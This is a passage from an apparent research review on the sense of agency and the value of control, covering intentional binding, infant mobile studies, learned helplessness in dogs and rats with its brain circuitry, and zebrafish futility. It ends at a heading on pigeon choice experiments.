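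*A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* explains even the twitch results without appealing to intention. The model assumes that people expect a certain time between a cause and its effect. Once they judge that one event caused another, the interval they perceive moves towards that expectation. Haggard's figures show how this could shorten one interval and lengthen another. When each event occurred alone, people judged presses to be 6 ms later than they were, twitches 83 ms later and tones 15 ms later. From these errors alone, a 250 ms interval should seem like 259 ms between a press and a tone, and 182 ms between a twitch and a tone. When the events occurred together, people's reports implied intervals of 198 ms for the press and 240 ms for the twitch. The longer interval shrank and the shorter one grew, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that the two should end up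 about equal, but the press interval ended up shorter than the twitch interval, though with nine people that could be noise.

Two meta-analyses from 2025 confirm that, on average, binding varies with how voluntary an action is. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025) combined 75 studies that used the clock and found a modest shift of the action and a large shift of the outcome, both greater for more voluntary actions. Mariano, Devoto and Zapparoli (2025), in *Feeling in control when things go well*, found stronger binding for freely chosen actions, and for good outcomes than for bad ones, although some studies of painful or morally charged outcomes showed the reverse. However, Kong and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons confounded intention with other possible causes of binding. If so, averaging those comparisons does not remove the problem.

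A preregistered experiment, in which the researchers recorded their hypotheses in advance, also counts against the standard reading. In *Intentional Binding Reflects Pair Dynamics and Sense of Agency*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) had people press a button alone, jointly with another person, or jointly with a computer. They expected binding to be strongest alone and weakest with the computer, but the kind of partner made no overall difference. Within human pairs, however, people who reported more agency showed more binding. Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how predictable the movement and its result are.

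Binding is a real effect, but a smaller binding score does not by itself show that someone feels less agency. Binding may not even be a single quantity. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite a finding that people's binding scores from the clock are uncorrelated with their scores from direct estimates of the interval.

### Acting under orders

This uncertainty affects a well-known use of the measure. Caspar and colleagues reported in 2016 that coercion weakens binding. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard then asked whether agency passes from the person who receives an order to the person who gives it (*Only giving orders?*, 2018). Volunteers took turns as commander, agent and victim, and the agent gave the victim painful shocks either on the commander's orders or by free choice. Agents showed less binding under orders. Commanders also showed less binding when they coerced someone, so the agency that the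 agents lost did not simply pass to the commanders.

This result may show that people under orders feel less agency over what they do, as the excuse "I was only following orders" implies. But an order also removes the choice between actions, and Mariano and colleagues found that freely chosen actions produce more binding in general. A commander has to wait for another person to act, which makes the timing harder to predict. A weaker feeling of agency also would not mean less control, since a person who can refuse still determines whether the shock is delivered.

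### Are effects rewarding in themselves?

Psychologists Noam Karsh and Baruch Eitam, who have studied the subject since 2015, argue that recognising an effect as one's own is rewarding in itself, as well as useful for correcting the next movement. *How agency shapes behavior and performance* sets out their framework, in which the rewarding confirmation that "I did it" may come from a match between prediction and sensation or from reasoning about causes. The evidence comes from experiments in which people respond faster when their responses produce a sensory effect that has no further value, and more often select the response that produced it.

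*Immediate action effects motivate actions based on the stimulus–response relationship* reports four experiments on how immediate effects speed up responses. People whose responses had an immediate effect reacted faster than people whose effects came late or not at all. The same person also responded faster when the effect was immediate than when it was late, so general alertness can't explain the difference. Target features that went with immediate effects did not speed responses by themselves, but people made the same movement faster in response to a stimulus they associated with immediate effects than to one they associated with late effects. The speed-up therefore depends on the pairing of a stimulus with a response, which psychologists have traditionally thought rewards such as food or money strengthen.

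If a late flash follows a press as reliably as an immediate one, the contingency and the person's control are the same, but the immediate flash is easier to recognise as one's own. These experiments therefore support White's idea that noticing a consequence is motivating more strongly than they support the idea that people value control as such.

*The Differential Impact of a Response's Effectiveness and its Monetary Value* (Karsh, Hemed and colleagues, 2020) reports six experiments that separately varied whether a response had an effect and how much money it earned. Effectiveness and money influenced responding differently, which is evidence against the idea that an otherwise worthless effect works like a very small payment. The effect could still have a learned value, because most people have learned from switches, keyboards and doorbells that a prompt click or flash means success. An immediate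 effect in an experiment also confirms that the press registered.

Reacting faster is weak evidence of wanting anything, because people can speed up without preferring one response to another. Choosing a response more often is better evidence, but if the responses are otherwise equal, even a slight habit could determine the choice. In a stricter test, experimenters would make clear that both keys register every press, then pay slightly less for the key that flashes and see whether people still chose it.

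### Feeling, judging, having and wanting

Suppose a lighting technician presses a key on every beat of a song, and the stage lights flash each time. He doesn't know that his control desk has come unplugged and that a computer is flashing the lights from the score. He has no control over them, since they would flash whatever he did. But each flash comes when he expects it, so he feels that he is causing it.

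When the technician notices the plug, he judges that he is not causing the flashes, though he may still feel that he is for as long as they keep time with his fingers. *Examining the effect of Libet clock stimulus parameters on temporal binding* credits Synofzik and colleagues with this distinction between a low-level feeling of agency and an explicit judgment about it. Researchers who measure both may get different results. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* cites a 2014 comparison by Dewey and Knoblich in which implicit and explicit measures did not necessarily capture the same aspect of agency. Conversely, if the desk worked but took five seconds to respond, the technician would have control and know it, but might hardly feel it.

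None of this shows whether he wants control. He might be glad to leave the lights to the computer, or he might plug the desk back in. If he plugged it in because the computer kept missing the beat, he would want control for the sake of a better show. He would more likely want control for its own sake if he plugged the desk in even when the computer's timing was as good as his.

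## Infants' detection and enjoyment of control

Adults may want control even when it has no practical use because they have learned over decades that control usually leads to rewards. Infants have had far less time to learn this, so if they also enjoy control, a learned association with reward is a less likely explanation. It is still possible, since a two-month-old has already cried for milk and received it many times.

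### The mobile experiments

In 1969, Carolyn and David Rovee ran a cord from the ankles of infants about ten weeks old to a mobile above the cot. The harder an infant kicked, the more the mobile moved. These infants soon kicked much more often, while infants who saw the mobile move but could not control it did not. Psychologists still use the procedure. Karasik, Robinson and Dodojonova (2026) write in *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect* that three-month-olds typically kick two to three times as often within minutes, and that 80 to 90% of infants in North American samples learn the connection in one session.

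Watson and Ramey (1972), in *Reactions to Response-Contingent Stimulation in Early Infancy*, studied pleasure as well as learning. They gave eight-week-olds a mobile at home for ten minutes a day over two weeks. For one group, the mobile turned when the infant pressed its head against a pressure-sensitive pillow. For a second group, it turned from time to time regardless of what the infant did, and for a third it hung still. Only infants in the first group moved their heads more as the days passed. Their mothers reported that, after a few days, the infants smiled and cooed at the mobile.

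The second group matters because infants may simply like moving mobiles. If they smile less at a mobile that turns by itself than at one they turn, movement alone can't explain the smiles. The comparison is still imperfect because a mobile that responds to an infant moves when the infant is active and probably alert, whereas one that turns by itself may move while the infant is drowsy or looking elsewhere. Mothers are also not neutral observers. The dissertation *Choice Responding in Infants and Preschoolers* (1987) describes the evidence that infants enjoy control as mostly observation and anecdotal reports of smiling and cooing.

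Watson, Hayes and Vietze, in *Response-contingent stimulation as a treatment for developmental failure in infancy*, describe an eight-month-old girl whose development was at the level of a six-week-old. She learned to turn a mobile by kicking a pillow, and at the same time she began to smile, for the first time, at both the mobile and her mother. Because there was no comparison child, it is unclear whether control made the difference or whether any new and lively stimulation would have had the same effect.

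### Excitement or control?

A mobile could make infants kick more even if they don't notice that they control it. Moving toys may excite infants, and infants may kick when excited. If so, when a ribbon connects an infant's leg to the mobile, a chance kick would move the mobile, the movement would excite the infant, and the excitement would produce more kicks.

Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, tracked the feet of 16 infants aged three to four months through four phases. A mobile first hung still, then an experimenter moved it, then the infant moved it with a ribbon tied to one foot, and finally the experimenter removed the ribbon and the mobile hung still again. Infants moved their feet 34% less when the experimenter moved the mobile than when it hung still, so a moving mobile does not simply excite them into kicking. With the ribbon on, the tethered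 foot moved an average of 6.42 metres in the first minute and 10.12 metres in each infant's most active minute. After the ribbon came off, the foot still moved 10.30 metres a minute.

Sloan and colleagues regard these results as a challenge to the traditional account, in which the mobile's movement is a reward that strengthens kicking. But a reward need not increase an action if it comes regardless of that action. A rat has no reason to press a lever when food comes anyway, and a rat that has learned to press usually continues for a while after the food stops. The increase in movement also looks smaller when compared with the baseline. Infants averaged 6.07 metres a minute while the experimenter moved the mobile. If that figure and the 34% drop describe the same foot, the infants had moved about 9.2 metres a minute before the mobile moved at all, and their most active minute with the ribbon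 was only about a tenth higher. Some infants increased their movement far more than this average suggests.

With the ribbon attached, infants typically moved for about three seconds and then stopped for about two. These pauses let an infant find out whether the mobile moves when the infant is still, which kicking alone cannot reveal. Infants may not pause for this purpose, however. They also froze when the experimenter moved the mobile, and surprise at a moving object could explain both behaviors.

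Some infants' kicking rose abruptly, and Sloan and colleagues interpret this as the moment an infant realises it can make things happen. They use the phrase "conscious agency", and Florida Atlantic University publicised the work under the title *Eureka! Groundbreaking Study Uncovers Origin of ‘Conscious Awareness’*. The study measured the positions of the infants' feet and a toy. These measurements can show that behaviour changed suddenly, but a simple learning program with no conscious experience could produce the same sudden change.

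Karasik and colleagues provide better evidence that infants learn which of their movements has the effect. They tested 26 three-month-olds in Tajikistan, where families keep infants that age bound in a cradle called a gahvora for 18 to 22 hours a day. Before training, the infants kicked about equally with both legs. Later in training, and after the experimenter disconnected the ribbon, they kicked more with the tethered leg. General excitement, or relief at leaving the cradle, should have affected both legs. The abstract states that all the infants learned, but they did so only on average, and 14 of the 26 reached the usual criterion of kicking at 1.5 times their earlier rate.

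Older infants can also work back from an effect to the action that produced it. The review *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* describes an experiment in which infants of 9, 12 and 18 months heard one sound whenever they touched a panel and another sound that was unrelated to their actions. When the experimenters later played both sounds, all three age groups touched the panel sooner after the sound they had produced.

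### When control stops

If infants enjoy control, losing it should upset them. Lewis, Alessandri and Sullivan (1990), in *Violation of Expectancy, Loss of Control, and Anger Expressions in Young Infants*, studied 80 infants between two and eight months old. For 48 of them, moving an arm triggered a display of pictures and sound, while the other 32 had no control over it. Coders classified the infants' facial expressions. While learning, infants with control showed more interest and joy than the others, and when the display stopped they showed more anger.

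Alessandri, Sullivan and Lewis (1990), in *Violation of Expectancy and Frustration in Early Infancy*, studied arm-pulling in a sample of the same size and make-up. Infants who had controlled the display pulled faster after it stopped than while it was working. The other infants were a yoked group, who had received the same display without controlling it and also lost it.

Losing the entertainment therefore cannot fully explain the difference in anger. It may explain part of it, since the infants with control had apparently enjoyed the display more and so had more to lose. In a later experiment, published in 2003, Sullivan and Lewis separated the loss of control from the loss of entertainment by leaving the display running but disconnecting it from the infant's arm. Infants became angrier but did not pull more.

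This is the strongest evidence here that losing control upsets infants, but they may instead dislike any broken expectation, since a pull that used to bring the display now often brought nothing. Experimenters could check by teaching infants that a tone predicts the display, then showing the display at random. If that made infants equally angry, losing control would not be the reason.

Karasik and colleagues observed something similar in Tajikistan, where infants fussed and cried much more after the experimenter disconnected the mobile. That phase came at the end of a fifteen-minute session, so tiredness might explain the fussing. The researchers argue that tiredness would build up gradually, whereas the fussing rose sharply at the disconnection. They accept, however, that only a group without a working mobile could show whether tiredness was the cause.

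Margaret Sullivan, who co-wrote both of the 1990 papers, is now cautious about how much an infant's face reveals about what it feels. In *A framework for infants' emerging affect-cognition interface*, Sullivan, Nimmapirat and Fiedler (2026) accept that researchers have largely discredited the idea of discrete infant emotions, each with its own expression. Infants' angry, sad and fearful faces do not reliably match the situations that should cause them. The three researchers still treat facial expressions as signs that an infant's arousal and its evaluation of events are changing, and they count anger among the responses that push an infant towards a goal. On that reading, the infants who lost control reacted negatively and tried to get the display back. The evidence does not show that they felt anger in the adult sense.

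The same caution applies to smiles, because White's feeling of efficacy is an experience, and neither kicking nor facial expressions can establish that an infant has it. In these experiments, the experimenter also decides when the infant's control starts and stops, and the infant never gets to choose between a mobile it controls and one that moves just as much without its control.

### Frightening toys and bolder monkeys

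Control can also change how infants respond to something unpleasant. In *Changing a Frightening Toy into a Pleasant Toy* (1978), the psychologist Megan Gunnar let some one-year-olds start a noisy mechanical toy themselves, while for others it started regardless of what they did. Giving infants control made the toy pleasant rather than frightening.

An infant who starts a noisy toy also knows when the noise is coming. Gunnar's follow-up, *Control, warning signals, and distress in infancy*, therefore compared control with a signal that announced the toy, in 66 one-year-olds. Control reduced fear in boys and made both sexes more inclined to approach the toy. The signal did not make either sex more inclined to approach, and it made girls more afraid. Knowing that the toy was about to start thus did not have the same benefits as starting it. But an infant who controls the toy can also leave it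 off or wait until they feel ready, and relief at having that protection would be an instrumental benefit of control.

*Control and early socioemotional development* (Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux, 1986) reports an experiment on whether growing up with control has lasting effects, using 20 infant rhesus monkeys raised in five groups of four. Monkeys in two "master" groups could work devices that delivered food, water and treats. Yoked monkeys had the same devices, but theirs did nothing, and they received food, water or treats whenever a master earned them. The masters later showed less fear of a mechanical toy robot and explored more.

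Because the food and treats were the same, nutrition cannot explain the difference. Early control over escape from harm protects rats against later helplessness, but the events here were pleasant, so the benefits of control are not limited to escaping harm. However, the evidence is weaker than it would be from 20 independent animals, because monkeys that live together influence one another. A single bold animal could have made its whole group bolder, so the two master groups are closer to two observations than to eight. The difference may also have arisen because living with devices that never worked made the yoked monkeys more timid, rather than because control made the masters braver.

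*Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses* (Roma, Champoux and Suomi, 2006) reports an experiment with a similar design on 12 infant monkeys. The monkeys had a lever for treats in their home cages for 12 weeks. Masters pressed more than yoked monkeys, but the two groups had similar baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol. As with any yoked design, neither experiment shows whether the monkeys wanted control.

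### Infants who prefer to watch what they do not control

Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, found that five-month-olds preferred watching a recording of another infant's legs to watching their own legs live. Each infant sat for four minutes in front of two television screens, one showing each video, and all the infants wore yellow booties. If infants wanted as much control as possible over what they see, they should have preferred the live video, which followed their movements exactly.

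The five-month-olds spent 65% of their looking time on the recording. In a second experiment, a bib and tray hid their legs from view, and the share was 66%. In a third, the recording showed each infant's own legs, filmed a few minutes earlier in the same clothes, and the share was 69%. The two pictures in that experiment differed mainly in whether they moved with the infant, and the infants could not see their legs directly, so they must have compared the picture with the feeling of their own movements. The comparator model describes a similar comparison, between what the brain predicts and what it senses.

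Bahrick and Watson also tested 29 three-month-olds, who watched the recording 47% of the time, no different from chance. But only three of them divided their time about evenly, while 14 mostly watched their own legs and 12 mostly watched the other infant's. Bahrick and Watson suggest that three-month-olds are partway through a shift in interest from themselves to others. They acknowledge that a habit of looking to one side would produce the same pattern. The shift is therefore much less certain than the preference at five months.

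The infants' preference for the recording is hard to reconcile with the idea that infants seek maximum control, because nothing they did affected it. If empowerment counted only what an infant saw, an infant that maximised it would watch the live screen. The prediction changes if empowerment also counts what the infant feels. Suppose an infant can make four different leg movements and can feel exactly which one it has made. Its sensations already carry the full 2 bits of information about its actions, so the live picture can add nothing. An infant that maximised empowerment would then have no reason to prefer either screen, and a little curiosity would be enough to draw it to the recording. The result rules out control over what they see as the infants' overriding motive, but they could still want control among other things.

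White's account fits somewhat better, because effectance fades once an activity offers no new possibilities, and five-month-olds have had months to get used to their legs. Looking is also a poor guide to enjoyment. Bahrick and Watson describe a 1979 study by Tiffany Field in which three-month-olds looked more at themselves in a mirror but smiled more at another infant.

Bahrick and Watson suggest that perfect contingency may help infants recognize which sights come from their own bodies. They build on Watson's proposal from the 1970s that infants first form the idea of a social partner through imperfect contingency. A mother, for example, often answers a smile, but not always and not always in the same way. Interest in such a partner would not conflict with a drive for control, because an unreliable partner can give an infant more influence than a reliable toy. A rattle that always sounds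 when shaken, and never otherwise, offers 1 bit of empowerment. A mother offers about 1.37 bits if she has four responses and her infant can bring about each one with a different signal 90% of the time, with the other three equally likely when the signal fails. However, Bahrick and Watson's recording did not respond to the infant at all, so testing whether infants prefer imperfect contingency would require a third picture that follows the infant's legs most of the time.

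## Control over harmful events and learned helplessness

The one-year-olds in Gunnar's study found a noisy toy less frightening when they could start it themselves. Psychologists have studied control over much worse events in animals, mostly with electric shocks. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier began this work as graduate students in the 1960s. Fifty years later, they concluded that their original explanation of their main result was backward.

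### The dogs that stopped trying

Two older students in Seligman and Maier's laboratory had found by accident that dogs shocked in one apparatus later failed to escape shocks in another, although they only had to jump over a barrier. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) asked whether the dogs failed because they had no control over the first shocks.

They strapped 16 dogs into harnesses and gave each one 64 shocks to the hind feet, about 90 seconds apart. Following the yoked design described earlier, eight of these dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads, and the other eight had panels that did nothing. A third group of eight received no shocks at this stage. Each shock to a yoked dog lasted as long as the first group's average on that trial. Later experiments instead matched each yoked animal to a particular partner, and later accounts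 wrongly suggest that this one did too. A yoked dog received 226 seconds of shock in total, about 3.5 seconds at a time. Most of the yoked dogs stopped pressing after about 30 shocks.

A day later, each dog went into a box with two compartments. On each of ten trials the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. The shock stopped when the dog jumped over the barrier into the other compartment, or 60 seconds after the lights had dimmed if it had not jumped.

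| Experience in the harness | Average time to jump | Average failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks the dog could end | 27.0 s | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| No shocks | 25.9 s | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |
| Shocks the dog could not end | 48.2 s | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |

Seligman and Maier had discarded two dogs from the first group because they never learned to press the panel, which could have made that group's results look better. But even if both had failed in the second box, the comparison would have been 2 failures of 10 against 6 of 8. When the experimenters retested the six failing dogs a week later, five still did not escape on any trial.

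Seligman and Maier proposed that the yoked dogs had learned that the end of a shock was not contingent on their actions. In the harness, a shock was as likely to end when a dog struggled as when it did not, so ΔP was zero for everything the dog could do. A dog that learned this would no longer expect action to bring relief, so it would have no incentive to act. It would still expect no relief from acting when it was shocked again in the second box. The researchers called this learned helplessness.

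This explanation also accounted for why some yoked dogs jumped the barrier, ending the shock, but then went back to sitting through later shocks. An untreated dog that escapes once reliably escapes again, but a dog that expects shocks to end regardless of what it does might take one successful jump for a coincidence.

Two simpler explanations did not fit the results. The yoked dogs had not just got used to shock, because the dogs with a working panel had received about as much of it and jumped normally. Nor had they learned a habit of bracing or crouching in the harness that later interfered with jumping, because dogs that the experimenters had paralysed with the drug curare during the first shocks showed the same failure.

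In a second experiment, nine dogs first learned to escape shocks by jumping the barrier. The next day they received 64 inescapable shocks in the harness, and a day later they returned to the box. They escaped about as well as dogs that had received no shocks in the harness, while nine dogs that had received the harness shocks without first learning to escape did much worse. Seligman and Maier later tested nine more dogs whose first shocks in the box were inescapable. Those dogs were not protected, so familiarity with the box or with shock cannot explain the result. The researchers called the protective effect of early control "immunization." The immunized dogs also pressed the harness panels more than the others, although pressing had no effect.

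### Passivity as the default

Two findings did not fit the theory well. In animals that had not yet faced the escape test, the effect of inescapable shock wore off within two or three days, which is surprisingly soon for a learned expectation. Inescapable shock also disturbed sleep, reduced eating and social contact, and exaggerated fear. A theory about expectations of escape could not readily explain these effects.

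Maier and Seligman (2016), in *Learned helplessness at fifty*, concluded that the original theory "got it backward" in claiming that animals learn to be passive. Passivity is their unlearned response to any prolonged harm. If they get the opportunity, they learn that they have control, and this learning suppresses the passivity.

The experiment with three groups of dogs could not have distinguished the two theories. According to the original theory, lack of control impairs later learning and shock by itself does not, whereas the revised theory is that shock impairs later learning and control prevents this. Both predict that dogs with a working panel and dogs without earlier shocks will escape later, and that yoked dogs will not. Adding a fourth group would not help, because an animal either can or cannot control the shocks it receives.

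The theories make different predictions about what would happen if experimenters could switch off the part of the brain that registers contingency. If animals become passive by learning that they lack control, the yoked animals should not become passive. If passivity is the default and animals have to learn that they are in control, the yoked animals should still be passive, and so should the animals that have control.

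### The circuit

Researchers have studied the effects of control over harmful events mostly in rats, using the tail shocks and small wheel described earlier. Each rat with a working wheel has a yoked partner.

The passivity depends on the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons in the rat's brainstem, roughly a third of which release the chemical messenger serotonin. Several other brain regions excite these neurons during shock, equally whether or not the rat has control. The serotonin goes to the amygdala, where it increases fear, and to the dorsal periaqueductal grey, where it inhibits escape. Baratta and colleagues report that destroying the dorsal raphe nucleus, or inhibiting its serotonin neurons during the shocks, prevents the later passivity. Activating those neurons with a drug produces the passivity without any shock.

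A loop of three brain regions appears to detect that turning the wheel ends the shock: the prelimbic cortex, part of the medial prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain; the dorsomedial striatum, deeper in the brain; and the mediodorsal thalamus, which sends signals back to the prelimbic cortex. Earlier research with food rewards had shown that rats use this loop to learn how an outcome depends on their actions. The dorsal raphe nucleus does not receive the sensory and motor signals it would need to detect that turning the wheel ends the shock.

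A separate set of prelimbic neurons projects to the dorsal raphe nucleus and excites inhibitory cells there, which inhibit the serotonin neurons. When a rat learns that the wheel works, these prelimbic neurons become active, the serotonin response subsides, and the rat does not become passive. The least certain step is how the loop activates these prelimbic neurons. The main evidence for this step is that stimulating the thalamus also activates them.

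The circuit also explains why the effects of inescapable shock are brief. Serotonin neurons carry receptors that inhibit the neurons' own activity. Prolonged high levels of serotonin make these receptors less sensitive for a few days, and during that time even a mild disturbance, such as meeting a young rat for five minutes, triggers a large release of serotonin.

### Control without protection, and protection without control

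In the most direct test of the two theories, researchers used a drug to silence the medial prefrontal cortex while rats received shocks. Rats with a working wheel learned to turn it as quickly as untreated rats. But their serotonin neurons responded as strongly as those of rats without control, and they later froze more and escaped poorly in a different box. The drug did not change the behaviour of yoked rats, or of rats that received no shocks. The revised theory predicts these results. Under the original theory, the drug should have improved the yoked rats' behaviour, at least if the same region would have registered their lack of control.

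In the opposite experiment, researchers activated the medial prefrontal cortex in yoked rats. These rats could not control the shocks, yet their serotonin response was weak and they later escaped well.

A third experiment blocked receptors for learning in two parts of the striatum. Blocking them in the dorsomedial striatum removed the protection, again without stopping the rats from turning the wheel. Blocking them in the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum, which supports habits, had no effect. A habit is a response that a situation triggers regardless of the response's outcome. A rat that presses a lever for food out of habit keeps pressing for a while when it is full or when pressing no longer affects whether it gets food, whereas a rat that presses to get food stops. Turning the wheel out of habit ends the shock just as well but does not seem to protect the rat.

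Being able to end the shock by turning the wheel is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to protect a rat. The experiment does not show that perceived control matters instead, or that the yoked rats with an activated prefrontal cortex believed they were ending the shocks. The drug could have acted directly on the neurons that quiet the dorsal raphe nucleus, protecting the rats without their detecting any control. The anaesthetic ketamine, which also activates these neurons, protected rats from the effects of inescapable shock a month after a single dose, presumably without making them believe they could end the shocks.

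### How long the protection lasts

In *Previous Experience with Behavioral Control over Stress*, Amat, Paul and colleagues (2006) examined immunization in the brains of male rats. Some rats received 100 tail shocks that they could end by turning a wheel. The requirement rose from a quarter turn to up to four full turns as they improved, to make sure that they were learning and not just twitching. Their yoked partners received the same shocks, and a third group stayed in their cages. A week later, all three groups received 100 inescapable shocks while a probe sampled serotonin in the dorsal raphe nucleus.

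During uncontrollable shock, serotonin rose sharply and stayed high in the rats that had been left in their cages, and equally in those that had already received inescapable shock. In the rats that had once had a working wheel, it rose only about as much as it normally does during shocks that a rat can control.

Amat and colleagues then tested whether other rats could learn to escape in a new box. Immunization failed if the researchers silenced the medial prefrontal cortex during either the first shocks or the inescapable ones a week later. A drug that stops neurons from making the new proteins needed for lasting memories blocked immunization when given before the first session but not before the second. The first session therefore seems to leave a lasting change in this region. Baratta and colleagues add that the drug does not interfere with the immediate benefit of control, so a treated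 rat can be protected that day but not a week later.

The protection can last much longer than a week. Rats that controlled shocks in adolescence, at 35 days of age, were still protected from the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later, as adults. The protection also extends to other kinds of harm. Control over shock protected rats from the effects of defeat by another rat a week later, even though the two events took place on different floors with different experimenters. Activating the medial prefrontal cortex gave rats this protection only if they were receiving shocks at the time.

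Control sometimes does more than cancel the effects of shock. In one experiment, rats competed for the only warm spot on a cold cage floor. Those that had controlled shocks a week earlier pushed back more and held the spot longer than rats that had never been shocked. The immunized dogs of 1967 may have been persistent in the same way, since they pressed useless panels more than dogs with no earlier experience of shock. Baratta and colleagues suggest that control and winning both teach an animal that effort brings results.

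### Where control makes no difference

Control over shock changes only some of its effects. Rats release the same amounts of stress hormones and show the same changes in functions such as heart rate whether or not they can end the shocks. Both groups afterwards run less in their exercise wheels and show less preference for sugar water, which researchers often treat as a sign that an animal takes less pleasure in things. Control also does not reduce freezing at the smell of a predator, a response that does not depend on the circuits that control affects. Baratta and colleagues conclude that controllable shock is not simply less unpleasant, and that control changes only the responses that particular circuits regulate.

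The passivity is also less general than the word "helplessness" suggests. *Learned helplessness in the rat* (1975) reports that rats that had received inescapable shock escaped normally by pressing a bar when one or two presses were enough, and were impaired only when escape took three. Amat and colleagues likewise tested for the deficit with a task in which rats had to cross the box and come back.

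A more serious limit is that nearly all the early research on this circuit used male rats, and when researchers tested females, control gave them no protection. The females turned the wheel as well as males did, but they were later just as fearful and as poor at escaping as females without control, and their serotonin neurons responded just as strongly.

This appears to be because females learn to use the wheel differently. After a session with a working wheel, markers of neural activity were high in the habit region of the striatum in females, but in the region that tracks contingency in males. When the researchers inactivated the habit region, control protected females too. Dopamine, another chemical messenger, rose briefly in the prelimbic cortex of males during the session but stayed high in females. Blocking one type of dopamine receptor there also allowed control to protect females.

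These interventions show that female rats have the protective circuit but do not normally engage it on this task. The task may be partly responsible. Female rats form habits faster than males when rewards depend mainly on the passage of time, and Baratta and colleagues regard the wheel task as similar to such schedules. They suggest trying a task in which relief depends more closely on how much the animal does. Until someone does, the claim that control protects against stress holds for male rats but needs qualification for females. Nobody knows whether people show a similar difference.

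### Futile swimming in fish

The brains of some animals do seem to detect the absence of control. Zebrafish larvae swim along with a moving visual pattern, which keeps them in place in a current. *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* describes an experiment in which larvae were held still in a gel, with their tails free, while moving stripes were projected beneath them. In one condition, each swimming movement shifted the stripes backwards, as if the fish were moving forward. In the other, the stripes kept moving in the same way whether or not the fish swam.

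Fish in the second condition stop swimming for a time. Mu and colleagues had identified the mechanism in 2019. When swimming has no effect, neurons in the hindbrain release noradrenaline (norepinephrine), which acts on support cells called radial astroglia, and these cells suppress swimming. The mechanism resembles the comparator model of agency because it depends on a mismatch between a movement and its expected visual result. It also resembles the theory that Maier and Seligman abandoned, because the futility of swimming itself causes the passivity.

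The zebrafish results are compatible with the findings in rats. The fish were not in pain and briefly gave up on one movement, whereas the shocked rats had trouble escaping in a new place a day later. An animal could have one mechanism that stops wasted effort and another that makes it passive under prolonged harm. *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* (Tan, Ang and Wee, 2022) lists two circuits for helpless behaviour in these fish, the one involving noradrenaline and glia and another involving the raphe.

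The noradrenaline neurons do more than detect futility. *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* reports that stimulating them for a minute changed swimming and breathing in much the same way as a shortage of oxygen does. Perhaps they fire whenever a fish would benefit from saving energy, including when it swims without getting anywhere.

### How people judge whether they have control

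People can come to believe that they lack control just by being told so, without suffering anything. Hiroto (1974) exposed people to noise and then tested whether they learned to escape it in a new task. People who had been unable to control the earlier noise did worse. People who were told beforehand that success in the task was a matter of chance also did worse than people who were told it was a matter of skill, although the instructions did not change how people's actions affected the noise.

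Believing that one's actions make no difference could keep someone from discovering that they do. Suppose a noise stops half the time when a person does nothing. Pressing a button might raise the probability to 0.8, or it might have no effect. Each time the noise stops after a press, the odds that the button works rise by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Someone who starts at even odds needs three such successes in a row to become 80% sure that the button works, while someone who starts out 95% sure that it has no effect needs ten. A person who stops pressing before then gets no further evidence, because without a press the noise stops half the time whether or not the button works.

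Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that the effect transfers between very different tasks. People who had faced inescapable tones were later worse at solving anagrams, and people who had faced insoluble problems were later worse at escaping noise. An expectation that effort is useless explains the second result more easily than a default response to prolonged harm does, since an insoluble problem does little harm. The revised theory may therefore be right about rats under shock while the original account still holds for people who repeatedly fail.

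Researchers still disagree about how to describe learned helplessness. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, accept much of the same neuroscience but still describe helplessness as something animals learn from repeated failure. They propose that people with depression could train a sense of controllability by learning to connect their actions with good outcomes. This is still a hypothesis about treatment. The experiments on rats give some reason to take it seriously, but they also suggest that practicing a successful response may not help if the response becomes a habit.

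### Detecting control and wanting it

In these experiments, the experimenter assigns each rat to a wheel that ends a shock or to one that does nothing. The results show that the brains of male rats detect control, and that detecting it changes how harmful events affect them. They do not show that rats seek control, because the rats do not choose which wheel they get. A rat with a working wheel would also turn it just as fast if it only wanted the shock to end.

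To find out, an experimenter would have to let the rat choose. The rat could first learn about two boxes, one with a working wheel and one with a wheel that does nothing, and then decide which to enter. In the second box, the experimenter could replay the lengths of the shocks the same rat had received in the first, so that both boxes gave the same amount of shock. If the rat still preferred the working wheel, it would be making the extra effort to turn it without getting less shock.

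Even then, the rat might have other reasons to prefer the working wheel. There, it can tell when a shock is about to end, and it can cut short the shocks that hurt most. A signal before the end of each replayed shock would remove the first advantage but not the second. Male rats are also less fearful after controllable shock than after uncontrollable shock, so they might prefer the working wheel because they feel better afterwards, in which case control would have only instrumental value.

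Testing female rats could help show whether rats prefer control because it protects them from later fear, since control does not normally protect females in this way. If females also preferred the working wheel, that protection could not be the reason. A lack of preference would be harder to interpret, because an animal that turns a wheel out of habit may not register that it has control.

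## Animals' preference for free choice and earned food

In the shock experiments, the rats could not choose between a wheel that worked and one that did nothing. When psychologists have let animals choose whether to have a choice, they have mostly used food as the reward. The preferences they have found are usually small and hard to interpret.

In 1970, Voss and Homzie found that rats preferred a maze route with a choice of paths to one without. But the route with a choice also had more maze to explore, so a rat that liked variety and didn't care about choosing would have preferred it too. An experimenter could test this by giving both routes two paths and, on one route, closing a path at random before each run. The rats would see as much of the maze over time on either route, but could choose their path on only one.

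### Pigeons and the concurrent-chain schedule

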